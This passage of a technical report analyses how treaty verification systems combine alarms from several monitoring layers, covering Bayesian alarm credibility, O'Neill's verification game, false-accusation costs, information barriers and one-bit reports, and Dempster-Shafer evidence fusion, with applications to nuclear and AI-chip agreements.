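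The 1,000 honest streams are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be, because all the streams for a given model reuse the same 250 test responses in different combinations. The 1 per cent limit is a mathematical result that holds only while honest behaviour stays as it was during calibration, with the same kinds of requests, model, hardware and software. A treaty body would have to recalibrate after every significant change, at a time when it had good reason to believe that the server was honest.

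The delay depends mostly on how large the violation is. deVadoss ran a monitor of this type on simulated systems whose failure rate rose from 2 per cent to a higher level halfway through 2,000 tasks. When the rate rose to 20 per cent, the monitor alarmed in every run, after an average of 55 tasks. When it rose to 8 per cent, the monitor alarmed in only 45 per cent of runs, and those alarms came after an average of 490 tasks.

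## How likely is it that an alarm means a violation?

A count of expected false alarms does not show how many of the alarms are real. A government that has just received a system alarm wants to know the probability that this one comes from a violation. The share of alarms that do is the system's *positive predictive value* (PPV). It depends on P_D and P_F, and also on the prior probability π that a site-year contains a violation. Bayes' rule gives

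PPV = π × P_D / [π × P_D + (1 − π) × P_F]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 site-years contain violations. Under the 2-of-6 rule, the six-layer system raises an alarm in about 96 of those 100 and in about 56 of the 9,900 without violations, so 63 per cent of its alarms are real. Under the OR rule, it raises about 100 real alarms and 1,130 false ones, so 8 per cent are real.

| Rule | PPV if π = 10% | PPV if π = 1% | PPV if π = 0.1% |
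|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 49% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 2-of-6 | 95% | 63% | 14% |
| 3-of-6 | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |

Nobody knows which column fits a given treaty, but a low prior probability of violation is plausible. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the theory of inspections, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

Each figure averages all the alarms a rule produces. Under 2-of-6, about 97 per cent of false alarms involve exactly two layers. At a prior of 1 per cent, an alarm from exactly two layers has a 20 per cent chance of being real, compared with 95 per cent for an alarm from exactly three. The table also assumes that the layers are independent. In the earlier example of a shared fault, which accounts for about half of each layer's false alarms, P_F is 1.15 per cent under 2-of-6 and 1.00 per cent under 3-of-6. At a prior of 1 per cent, the PPV is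 then 46 and 45 per cent respectively, so requiring a third layer to alarm does not make the result more credible.

### Why states disagree about the same alarm

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P_D / P_F

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of a system alarm, which is about 8.7 under OR, 169 under 2-of-6 and 5,400 under 3-of-6. For an alarm to raise an observer's probability of a violation from a prior π to 50 per cent, the ratio has to reach (1 − π)/π, which is 4 for a prior of 20 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

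Suppose a suspicious state puts the prior probability of a violation at 20 per cent and a sceptical state puts it at 0.1 per cent. After a 2-of-6 alarm, the suspicious state should raise its estimate to 98 per cent and the sceptical state to 14 per cent. Any evidence with a likelihood ratio between 4 and 999 leaves the suspicious state above 50 per cent and the sceptical state below it. A 3-of-6 alarm would put both above 50 per cent, at 99.9 and 84 per cent respectively.

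Neither state has made a mistake, because a prior can rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture (O'Neill 1991). O'Neill compared the Reagan administration's 1987 list of twelve certain or likely Soviet violations with a rebuttal by the Arms Control Association, which favoured arms control. Six of the disputes were about facts alone, and the administration and the association could have reached opposite conclusions on these even if they had agreed about the strength of the evidence.

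Priors can also change for reasons unrelated to the monitored sites. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* says that monitoring technique only improves, whereas political relations can turn from détente to confrontation "almost overnight". If a border crisis raised the sceptic's prior from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the same 2-of-6 alarm would mean a 90 per cent probability of violation instead of 14 per cent.

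Domestic opinion may also push a government towards a higher prior. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from a conservative American think tank, cited a poll in which 65 per cent of respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. A government that answers to such voters would find it hard to defend a prior of 1 in 1,000 in public, even though the poll measured general distrust and not the probability of cheating at one site in one year.

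Very hostile states, by contrast, need strong evidence to bring their estimated probability of a violation below 50 per cent. If a state starts at 90 per cent, a year without a system alarm lowers its estimate to 27 per cent under 2-of-6, but only to 62 per cent under 3-of-6. The 3-of-6 rule, whose alarms convince the sceptic, is therefore worse at reassuring a hostile state.

### How a better system can make alarms more ambiguous

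In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the United States would seek verification provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill argued that this was the wrong aim. Better verification deters cheating, so the prior probability of a violation falls. When an alarm comes, the observer has more reason to trust the equipment but also more reason to doubt that the other side cheated. If the second effect is larger, the probability of a violation after an alarm moves closer to 50 per cent, where ambiguity is greatest.

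His model has an Inspectee, who decides whether to cheat, and an Observer, who sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to accuse. In his main example, the evidence is a single indicator that shows "guilty" or "innocent". Only the Inspectee knows its gain from undetected cheating, A. The Observer knows only that A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A cheating Inspectee loses 1 if accused, while a complying Inspectee gets 0 whether or not it is accused. The Observer gets 1 if the Inspectee complies and the treaty survives, 0 if it makes an accusation, and −1 if it misses a violation. It therefore does best to accuse when the probability of a violation is above 50 per cent.

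If h is the probability that cheating leads to an accusation, cheating pays when A(1 − h) − h is positive, or

A > h / (1 − h)

O'Neill looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own, before and after the Observer switches to a better indicator.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading under violation | 30% | 76% |
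| "Guilty" reading under compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating before any evidence | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |
| Observer accuses after "guilty" | always | 62% of the time |
| Observer accuses after "innocent" | 2.6% of the time | never |

The likelihood ratio of a "guilty" reading rises about fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.6, but the prior odds of cheating fall almost ninefold. If the prior probability of cheating had stayed at 53 per cent, a violation would have been 90 per cent likely after a "guilty" reading from the improved indicator.

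The Observer is better off with the improved indicator. O'Neill puts the Observer's expected benefit at 0.89, compared with 0.73 with the original, but these figures seem to contain a sign error that counts a missed violation as a gain of 1. With the payoffs he states, they should be 0.77 and 0, and the wider gap strengthens his point.

In a second example, with different payoffs, both sides prefer a better indicator even though it slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new indicator is especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the Observer becomes more cautious and its false accusation rate falls from 24 to 10 per cent.

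### How far O'Neill's result depends on his assumptions

The 50 per cent in the table comes from the Observer's payoffs. If the Observer accused after every "guilty" reading from the improved indicator, nobody would gain by cheating. Every alarm would then be false, so the Observer would stop accusing, and cheating would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the Observer is indifferent between accusing and staying silent, which with these payoffs requires a 50 per cent chance that an alarm means a violation. If missing a violation were ten times as bad as a false accusation, that chance would be 9 per cent.

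The result also requires that the Observer can deter enough of the population. In the example, no Inspectee would gain enough from cheating to do it if the Observer always acted on the improved indicator. If more than about 18 per cent of Inspectees would cheat whatever the Observer did, a "guilty" reading from the improved indicator would mean a higher probability of violation than one from the original, and the paradox would disappear.

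O'Neill's example assumes that a false accusation does the Inspectee no harm, but the paradox holds without this assumption. If a false accusation does half as much harm as a correct one, the probabilities of cheating before and after the evidence stay the same. But compliance becomes less attractive, so the Observer has to accuse more often to keep the probability of cheating from rising. With the original indicator, the Observer's false accusation rate rises from 22 to 36 per cent.

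The model also gives each side only two choices. A real observer who puts the probability of a violation at 50 per cent can look for more evidence before accusing anyone. O'Neill describes a test-ban provision for drilling at a suspicious site to look for radioactivity, which would bring false accusations close to zero.

In the six-layer system, moving from the OR rule to the 2-of-6 rule multiplies the likelihood ratio of an alarm by 19, so alarms would become less credible only if potential violators responded so strongly that the odds of a violation fell more than 19-fold. O'Neill has shown that low ambiguity is a poor measure of a verification system's quality, but has not shown that better systems usually produce more ambiguous alarms.

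### When false accusations hurt complying states

Monitoring deters a state by making compliance more attractive than violation, and false accusations reduce that difference. Let d be the state's gain from an undetected violation, b its penalty for a detected one, and e its cost from a false accusation. Suppose every system alarm leads to an accusation. Compliance then has an expected value of −e × P_F, and violation has one of (1 − P_D) × d − P_D × b. The state complies if

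P_D × (b + d) ≥ d + e × P_F

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) derives a more general version of this condition for a treaty limiting nuclear tests. If a false accusation harms the inspected state as much as a correct one, the condition becomes b × (P_D − P_F) ≥ d × (1 − P_D). A system that alarms at random has P_D equal to P_F, so it does not deter violations.

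In this example, d = 4, b = 1 and e = 2. The false accusation does more harm here because, as Weissenberger assumes, a violator keeps part of its gain even after detection. The system is a single layer whose readings follow the bell curve from the earlier examples, with a mean 2.31 standard deviations higher under violation.

| P_F | P_D | P_D needed for deterrence | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
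| 5% | 75% | 82% | no |
| 10% | 85% | 84% | yes |
| 20% | 93% | 88% | yes |
| 40% | 98% | 96% | yes |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | no |

If a false accusation did the state no harm, a P_D of 80 per cent would be enough to make it comply, and this layer reaches that at a P_F of 7 per cent. With the harm included, the state complies only if P_F is between about 9 and 47 per cent. Below that range the layer misses too many violations, and above it a complying state is accused almost as often as a violating one. If e were no larger than b, there would be no upper limit.

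At the false alarm rates a treaty would probably accept, this direct effect is small. With the same d and b, the 2-of-6 rule would still deter the state unless the loss from a false accusation reached about 140, or 35 times the gain from cheating. A larger danger is that governments will stop acting on alarms that usually turn out to be false. If they acted on only half of the 2-of-6 alarms, a violation would lead to an accusation 48 per cent of the time, far below the 80 per cent needed.

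Weissenberger also considers when the inspecting state is better off not monitoring. Suppose some partners would comply anyway and the rest would comply only if monitored. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the share of partners who comply only if monitored exceeds P_F × r, where r is the inspecting state's loss from a false accusation divided by its loss from an undetected violation. If r is one half, the OR rule is worthwhile when more than 5.7 per cent of partners comply only if monitored, and the 2-of-6 rule when more than 0.3 per cent do.

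### Announcing the rule in advance

Game theorists have reached different conclusions about how much false alarms matter. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, study a nuclear plant that receives two surprise inspections a year and a thorough one at the end that catches any violation. The operator's gain grows with the time a violation stays hidden. With d now the gain from a full year, and p_D and p_F the probabilities for each surprise inspection, the operator complies if

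b/d ≥ [1 + p_F × (e/d) × (2 + p_D)] / (1 + 2p_D)

With a detection probability (p_D) of 0.6 and no false alarms, the penalty has to be at least 45.5 per cent of the full-year gain. If the false alarm probability (p_F) is 5 per cent and a false alarm causes the operator a loss equal to 30 per cent of that gain, the minimum penalty rises to 47.2 per cent. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors may ignore false alarms when planning their visits. That is reasonable where inspectors can clear up a false alarm with a modest, fixed loss, as the model assumes, but a public accusation between rival states could do far more harm.

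False alarms matter more when the inspectorate can choose p_F. In their monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger report that if p_F is one of the inspectorate's moves in the game, the operator still violates with some probability in equilibrium. If the inspectorate instead announces p_F beforehand and credibly commits to it, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*, it can sometimes induce full compliance. In some cases this works only if p_F lies between a lower and an upper limit, as in the single-layer example. Without false alarms, such a commitment generally makes no difference to the outcome.

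In O'Neill's example, if the Observer could bind itself to accuse after 66 per cent of "guilty" readings from the improved indicator, nobody would gain by cheating, and the Observer's expected benefit would rise from 0.77 to 0.93. But every accusation would then be false, and the Observer would know it. O'Neill therefore leaves commitment out of his model, reasoning that a sensible government would not carry out such a threat unless forced to. Avenhaus and colleagues, by contrast, consider leadership well suited to inspection, and the monograph argues that an inspectorate can credibly announce its strategy and keep to it.

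The disagreement is partly about who has to act. An inspectorate can plausibly commit to visiting a site after every system alarm, even if it expects to find nothing. A promise by governments to sanction a state they thought innocent would be much less believable. A treaty can make backing down politically harder by fixing the response in advance. A War on the Rocks commentary on verifying limits on AI chip use describes such an agreement, in which the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

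## What is lost when a layer reports only pass or fail?

In most of the calculations so far, each layer reports to the central body only whether it has alarmed. That one-bit report is usually based on a number, such as a weight or a count rate, which the central body never sees.

Suppose two layers from the running example each produce a reading of 1.9. The threshold is 2.05, so both report a pass. Two silent layers have a likelihood ratio of 0.17, so the reports favour compliance by 6 to 1. But the likelihood ratio of a reading x in this example is

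L(x) = exp(2.31x − 2.31²/2)

which is 5.6 when x is 1.9. Together, the two readings favour violation by 31 to 1.

One-bit reports can also mislead in the other direction. If two layers read 2.1 and the other four read 0, the 2-of-6 rule raises an alarm. The one-bit reports favour violation by 25 to 1, but the six readings favour compliance by about 550 to 1.

### Why inspected states want short reports

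States accept this loss because readings can reveal secrets. If a treaty required a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to check that each object was a real warhead without learning how it was built. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) reports that worries about leaks have kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

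The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a set of hardware, software and procedures that separates a secret measurement from a display the inspector may see. MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, specified one for a storage site at Mayak in Russia. A neutron counter and a gamma-ray spectrometer would feed raw data into a closed system. The system would determine whether plutonium was present, whether it was metallic, and what its mass and isotopic ratio were, then compare the results with agreed thresholds. The inspector would see only red and green lights.

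Users of AI chips may well have similar objections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects them to worry that verification would expose their data and software to spies. The later proposal by Baker and colleagues therefore includes compliance tests that output only yes or no. This limit also makes it safer for the inspected company to accept test questions it has not seen. A company that sees the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them, but unseen questions might extract secrets, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for that.

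### How much information one bit keeps

Nothing computed from a reading can contain more information about a question than the reading itself. This is the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the central body had the readings, it could still apply any rule designed for the reports, by first working out what each layer would have reported. So at any given P_F, the best rule for readings detects at least as many violations as the best rule for reports.

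A report that preserves the likelihood ratio loses nothing. A layer could reduce a year of video to one number without loss if it could calculate the ratio for the whole recording. A one-bit report on a seal also loses nothing if the seal has only two possible readings, broken or intact.

For weak signals with bell-shaped noise, the loss has a simple formula. Suppose a violation raises a layer's average reading by a small amount, δ, and the reading has a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from many such layers grows with the squared shift in the average divided by the variance, which is δ² for each full reading. Now let each layer report 1 if its reading is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 rises by about δ/√(2π), because 1/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at its centre. The variance of the report is 1/4, so each report contributes

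(δ²/2π) / (1/4) = (2/π) × δ² ≈ 0.64 × δ²

A hundred one-bit reports carry about as much information as 64 full readings. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) calls this a long-standing result, and radio engineers know it as a loss of about 2 decibels.

But the 64 per cent applies only to a threshold at the centre of the curve, where half of all layers would alarm even with no violation. At a threshold of 1, a one-bit report of a weak signal keeps 44 per cent of the information, and at the running example's threshold of 2.05 it keeps 12 per cent. A treaty that combines pass-or-fail reports with high thresholds to avoid false alarms therefore loses most of the evidence about small violations.

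The loss is smaller for the running example's larger violation, which shifts readings by 2.31. If information is measured by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a report with the threshold at 2.05 keeps 63 per cent of it when the state is violating and 30 per cent when it is complying. It keeps less under compliance because a pass covers every reading below the threshold, from very reassuring to borderline. The best threshold also depends on the question. *Decentralized Multihypothesis Sequential Detection* (2010) chooses one-bit thresholds for readings whose possible averages are one standard deviation apart, and the best ones keep 63 to 64 per cent of the information.

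The loss also depends on the shape of the noise. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, a one-bit report with its threshold at the centre loses no information about a weak signal. Counting such reports is then better than averaging the readings, because a few extreme readings can distort an average. The one-bit loss can also vanish when unwanted echoes are stronger than the receiver's own noise, as *One-Bit Coherent Distributed Radar Detection in Clutter via Velocity-Plane Search* (2026) describes.

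*Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better at Low SNR* (2011) shows that a radio link can recover the whole 2 decibels if the sender redesigns its signals to suit the receiver, which a violator would have no reason to do.

### What two or three bits recover

A two-bit report can distinguish four levels, with three cut points, and a three-bit report can distinguish eight, with seven. For weak signals in bell-shaped noise, the best cut points lie midway between the average readings of neighbouring intervals. With two bits, these are −0.98, 0 and 0.98, and the report keeps 88 per cent of the information, compared with 97 per cent for three bits. Evenly spaced cut points do almost as well. *On the capacity of the dither-quantized Gaussian channel* (2014) cites about 95 per cent for three bits, measured by how much data a weak radio signal can carry.

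A treaty would need higher cut points, because it has to separate strong evidence from very strong evidence. Here is a possible two-bit report for the running example, with the old threshold as its highest cut point:

| Reading | Points | Probability under compliance | Probability under violation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 0 | 75.8% | 5.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | 1 | 16.1% | 12.8% | 0.8 |
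| 1.4 to 2.05 | 2 | 6.1% | 21.6% | 3.6 |
| Above 2.05 | 3 | 2.0% | 60.3% | 30 |

The two readings of 1.9 now score two points each and correctly favour violation, though by 13 to 1 rather than the true 31 to 1.

With six layers, the central body can add the points and alarm when the total is high enough. The next table compares this rule with the best counting rule for one-bit reports and with the best rule for full readings:

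| Each layer sends | P_D at P_F = 0.57% | P_D at P_F = 0.0026% |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 98.3% | 74% |
| Two bits | 99.6% | 88% |
| Full reading | 99.9% | 95% |

The two-bit rule alarms at 8 points out of 18 in the first column and at 12 in the second. Its false alarm probabilities, 0.48 and 0.0023 per cent, are slightly below the stated limits. Its cut points are round numbers chosen for convenience, and a search could probably improve them. At the stricter limit, the second bit recovers about two thirds of the detection that one-bit reports lose.

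### What the extra bits give away

Whether a second bit per report is worth the risk depends on the secret it could leak. Six layers at 200 sites send 1,200 reports a year, which total 150 bytes at one bit each or 300 bytes at two. Either is far too little to carry the weights of a large AI model, which can fill terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm or a small amount of training data. Some secrets are much shorter, such as the mass of plutonium in a warhead. If the display for that mass had four levels instead of two, each measurement would narrow down the number the owner wants to hide.

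Even a pass/fail result can reveal information that it was supposed to hide. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues modelled an object containing caesium and either cobalt or yttrium. The inspector was supposed to learn whether the object was legitimate, but not which second metal it contained. The information barrier showed "valid" if the gamma-ray count fell within a set range. With a wide range, the result could leak nearly 0.8 bits of the one-bit secret in the worst case, taken over everything the inspector might already believe. For instance, an inspector who already knew that every yttrium object was a hoax could learn the metal from the result. A narrower range leaked very little and still gave useful evidence of legitimacy.

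Macdonald and Kemp's measure also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. The owner can calculate the part that depends on how closely the secret is related to the measurement, but can only guess the part that depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were. An inspector who gave a green light a 1 per cent chance, when it was certain, would learn 6.6 bits from it by this measure. Repeating a fixed measurement reveals more, although each repetition usually adds less than the one before. An inspector who may choose a new threshold after each answer, however, can halve the possible range every time, so ten answers locate a number to within one part in 1,024. Limiting the length of reports therefore protects the secret only if the parties also limit how often the inspector can ask and restrict who chooses the questions.

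Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which tests normally output only yes or no, but may output more if a finding is unclear and the inspected side cooperates. But a pass-or-fail report cannot show that a finding is unclear, because it records a reading of 1.9 as a pass, so the report would need a third value. If "unclear" meant a reading between 1.4 and 2.05, at least one of six layers would report it in 31 per cent of complying site-years, and at least two would in 4.7 per cent. The parties would probably want to wait until two layers reported "unclear" before releasing more information.

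### Combining the readings inside a protected device

The layers could instead send their full readings to a closed device that adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and outputs only the final finding. In the running example, compared with separate pass-or-fail reports, this would raise detection at the stricter limit from 74 to 95 per cent and reduce the output from six bits per site-year to one.

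Both sides would have to trust the device. The inspected state needs to know that nothing except the result can leave it, and the inspector needs to know that the result isn't false. Baker and colleagues describe a computing cluster that the inspector supplies and operates inside a space controlled by the inspected state, which blocks radio signals and checks everything that leaves. Another option is Confidential Computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers could hack current versions.

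A third option is to use cryptography. Each layer can split its score into random-looking shares and send them to computers owned by different parties. The computers can then add the scores and compare the total with the limit without any one of them having access to a score. This keeps the scores secret as long as the owners do not pool their shares, but it cannot show that the scores were correct.

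Modern digital devices are very hard to check. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note that information barriers are likely to contain chips with millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary analog parts, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. It shows two neutron counts but never the full spectrum, and a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness prevents the inspector from inferring the design from the counts. In tests, the barrier distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues leave open how to check the detector and cables, and how to rule out tampering during manufacture or shipping.

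A device of this kind can easily add six scores, but some of the AI layers may need whole computing clusters to produce them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is schematic, and somebody would still have to analyse the recordings.

Even a pass-or-fail device that both sides trust would not show how strong the evidence is. With full readings and a P_F of 0.57 per cent, an alarm has an average likelihood ratio of about 175. A typical violation gives a ratio of about 9 million, while an alarm that only just reaches the limit has a ratio of 0.18, which favours compliance. If one site-year in 100 contains a violation, the average alarm has a 64 per cent chance of being real and the weakest has a 0.2 per cent chance. Governments that saw only "alarm" could not tell these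 cases apart. At the stricter P_F of 0.0026 per cent, even the weakest alarm has a ratio of about 1,000.

A bare alarm also doesn't show which layers caused it, so inspectors would not know where to look. Nobody could see, for example, that all six readings had jumped during a power cut. The device could check the power log itself, but only for faults its designers thought of. One mistake in its program could affect every site at once.

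The parties can recover some of the lost information without releasing the readings. At Mayak, the inspector would have been able to watch every step of the calculation whenever the object under test was unclassified. A fusion device could let inspectors do the same with staged readings. It could also output a few grades of evidence instead of one bit. Or it could flag the part of a declaration that needs a closer look, as Baker and colleagues suggest human auditors do.

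None of this would correct a wrong likelihood ratio in the device's program. To set those ratios, the parties need to know how each layer's readings are distributed under compliance and under violation. For most of the proposed AI layers, nobody has measured either distribution.

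## How can evidence from untested layers be combined?

Chair and Varshney's weighted sum needs each layer's p_D and p_F, but a new layer has no record of either. The central body could insert guesses, but the result would look as precise as one based on measured rates.

### Leaving part of the belief uncommitted

An analyst who gives a violation a probability of 50 per cent may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys a theory that distinguishes these two situations. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

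Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total *mass* of 1 for each source among "violation", "compliance" and "either". Mass on "either" represents evidence that doesn't distinguish between the two. *Belief* in a violation is the mass on "violation". *Plausibility* is that belief plus the mass on "either", so it equals 1 minus the belief in compliance.

Such masses might come from the chance that a witness is reliable. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces the idea to George Hooper, a bishop who wrote about testimony in the seventeenth century. If a witness has a 70 per cent chance of being reliable, the testimony justifies a belief of 0.7 in what the witness says. The other 0.3 stays uncommitted, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

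Suppose two untested layers alarm, and each alarm puts 0.7 on violation and 0.3 on "either". Both layers are unreliable with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so together they put 0.91 on violation and 0.09 on "either". A third layer is silent, which puts 0.5 on compliance and 0.5 on "either". *Dempster's rule* multiplies the masses and gives each product to whatever both sides allow:

| | Silence says compliance (0.5) | Silence says either (0.5) |
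|---|---|---|
| Alarms say violation (0.91) | contradiction: 0.455 | violation: 0.455 |
| Alarms say either (0.09) | compliance: 0.045 | either: 0.045 |

The contradiction is an impossible case, in which a reliable alarm and a reliable silence disagree. Dempster's rule deletes it and divides the other masses by their total, 0.545, a step known as *normalisation*:

belief in violation = 0.455 / 0.545 ≈ 0.83

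plausibility of violation = (0.455 + 0.045) / 0.545 ≈ 0.92

Analysts who distrust a source can *discount* it before combining it with others. They multiply its masses on violation and compliance by their degree of trust and move the remainder to "either". If they only half trust the second alarm, its mass on violation falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the final belief is 0.67, and the plausibility is 0.84.

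### When sources conflict

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, and Sentz and Ferson retell it. One doctor gives a patient a 99 per cent probability of meningitis and a 1 per cent probability of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99 per cent probability of concussion and a 1 per cent probability of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

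The same thing could happen in treaty verification. Suppose one layer assigns 0.99 to an undeclared building and 0.01 to compliance, while another assigns 0.99 to falsified records and 0.01 to compliance. If the analysts treat the two violations as mutually exclusive, Dempster's rule assigns 1 to compliance, although each layer assigned it only 0.01. The problem disappears if the analysts consider only "violation" and "compliance", because both layers then assign 0.99 to violation.

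Defenders of the rule blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for a statistics package, cites a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni that makes this argument. Because neither doctor considered the other's main diagnosis, the page combines their opinions with an "or" rule, which keeps any diagnosis that either doctor allows. This assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of 0.02.

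But the "or" rule would be nearly useless to a treaty body. In the example of two alarms and one silence, it moves all the mass to "either", so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. Discounting works better. If the analysts discount both layers by 5 per cent in the treaty version of Zadeh's example, belief in one violation or the other becomes 0.96 and belief in compliance 0.01.

Critics answer that analysts would have to know how much to discount. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every such problem. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, describe a case in which a second source has no effect even though it disagrees with the first. In a simple version, one layer assigns all its mass to violation and another assigns 0.9 to compliance and 0.1 to "either".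 Dempster's rule leaves the belief in violation at 1. Discounting the first layer by 1 per cent lowers it to 0.91, and discounting by 5 per cent lowers it to 0.66. For an untested layer, analysts have no data for choosing between 1 and 5 per cent. A treaty that used this theory should at least forbid any source from ruling out compliance completely.

Other rules treat the conflict differently. Ron Yager's rule moves the contradictory mass to "either" instead of deleting it. Averaging the sources' masses avoids multiplication altogether. For two alarms and one silence, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

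| Rule | Belief in violation | Plausibility of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Yager | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Averaging | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| "Or" | 0 | 1 |

*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule still makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule leaves 0.99 of the belief uncommitted, and a rule by Dubois and Prade assigns 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion".

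Dezert and colleagues also tried a physical comparison. They designed a circuit with three lamps and two branches, with the currents in each branch proportional to one doctor's probabilities. With both branches on, the lamps for meningitis and concussion each received about 45 per cent of the current and the tumour lamp about 10 per cent. They conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence, because currents add, so the circuit was bound to reproduce averaging. The published currents also come from circuit-simulation software. Neither comparison measures how often each rule would flag an innocent state or miss a guilty one.

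### Shared evidence and the base rate

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which Shafer states as a requirement that their uncertainties be distinct. If one faulty power supply caused both alarms, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the combined mass on violation should stay at 0.7 instead of rising to 0.91. Combining this with the silent layer's report would then give a belief in violation of 0.54, not 0.83.

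The calculation also leaves out how rare violations are, which is a larger problem for a treaty. The central body can add this rarity as one more source, assigning 0.01 to violation, 0.99 to compliance and nothing to "either". The belief and plausibility of a violation then both fall to about 0.05.

With only two hypotheses, there is a quick way to check this. Under Dempster's rule, each report acts on the prior odds like a likelihood ratio equal to

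plausibility of violation / plausibility of compliance

This ratio is 1/0.3, or 3.3, for an alarm and 0.5/1, or 0.5, for silence. Two alarms and one silence therefore multiply the odds by 3.3 × 3.3 × 0.5, or about 5.6, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into a probability of 5 per cent. Once the body adds a prior, it has chosen likelihood ratios, even if unintentionally. A mass of 0.7 implies that an alarm is 3.3 times as probable under violation as under compliance. In the running example, where the ratio is 30, the mass would be 0.97.

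Sentz and Ferson describe belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on the true probability. But with a prior of 1 per cent, the probability here is far below the lower bound of 0.83. A government that read "between 83 and 92 per cent" as the chance of a violation would be badly misled. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that 0.83 measures only how far these three reports support a violation, and that any evidence about the base rate should be included in the calculation too. But the treaty body would have to explain this every time it published a figure.

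The combination must also count the prior only once. Dezert and colleagues point out that Dempster's rule disagrees with Bayes' rule when sources give ordinary probabilities and the prior is informative. Suppose two analysts both start from a prior of 1 per cent, and each sees an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 30. Each then calculates a probability of 23 per cent. Dempster's rule combines these two results into 8 per cent, because it counts the low prior twice. Bayes' rule, which counts it once, gives 90 per cent. Brodzik and Enders, in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe another case in which the combined masses differ from the corresponding probabilities.

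### Learning the error rates from tests

A Bayesian treats p_D and p_F as uncertain and updates them with test results. The usual tool is the *Beta distribution*, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). When both parameters are 1, the curve is flat, so every value of p_D is equally probable before any test. Each staged violation that the layer detects adds 1 to a, and each one it misses adds 1 to b.

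Three successes in three tests turn the flat Beta(1, 1) prior into Beta(4, 1), whose mean is 0.8. There is still a 5 per cent chance that p_D is below 0.47, but averaging over all possible values of p_D gives a probability of 0.8 that the layer will catch the next violation of the same kind.

The same method works for p_F, with complying site-years as the tests. The likelihood ratio of one alarm is then the mean of p_D divided by the mean of p_F. Suppose the mean of p_D is 0.8 and the layer has run for 50 complying site-years. The next table shows the likelihood ratio for three starting distributions, depending on whether the layer raised a false alarm in that time:

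| Starting distribution for p_F | No false alarm | One false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 42 | 21 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 82 | 27 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 408 | 37 |

When testing has produced no false alarms, the choice of starting distribution changes the weight of an alarm about tenfold. If the prior probability of violation is 1 per cent, a single alarm raises it to 30 per cent in the first row and 80 per cent in the last. More testing does not narrow this gap if there are still no false alarms. After 500 site-years without one, the likelihood ratios are about 400 and 4,000. One false alarm in 50 site-years brings the ratios within a factor of two of each other.

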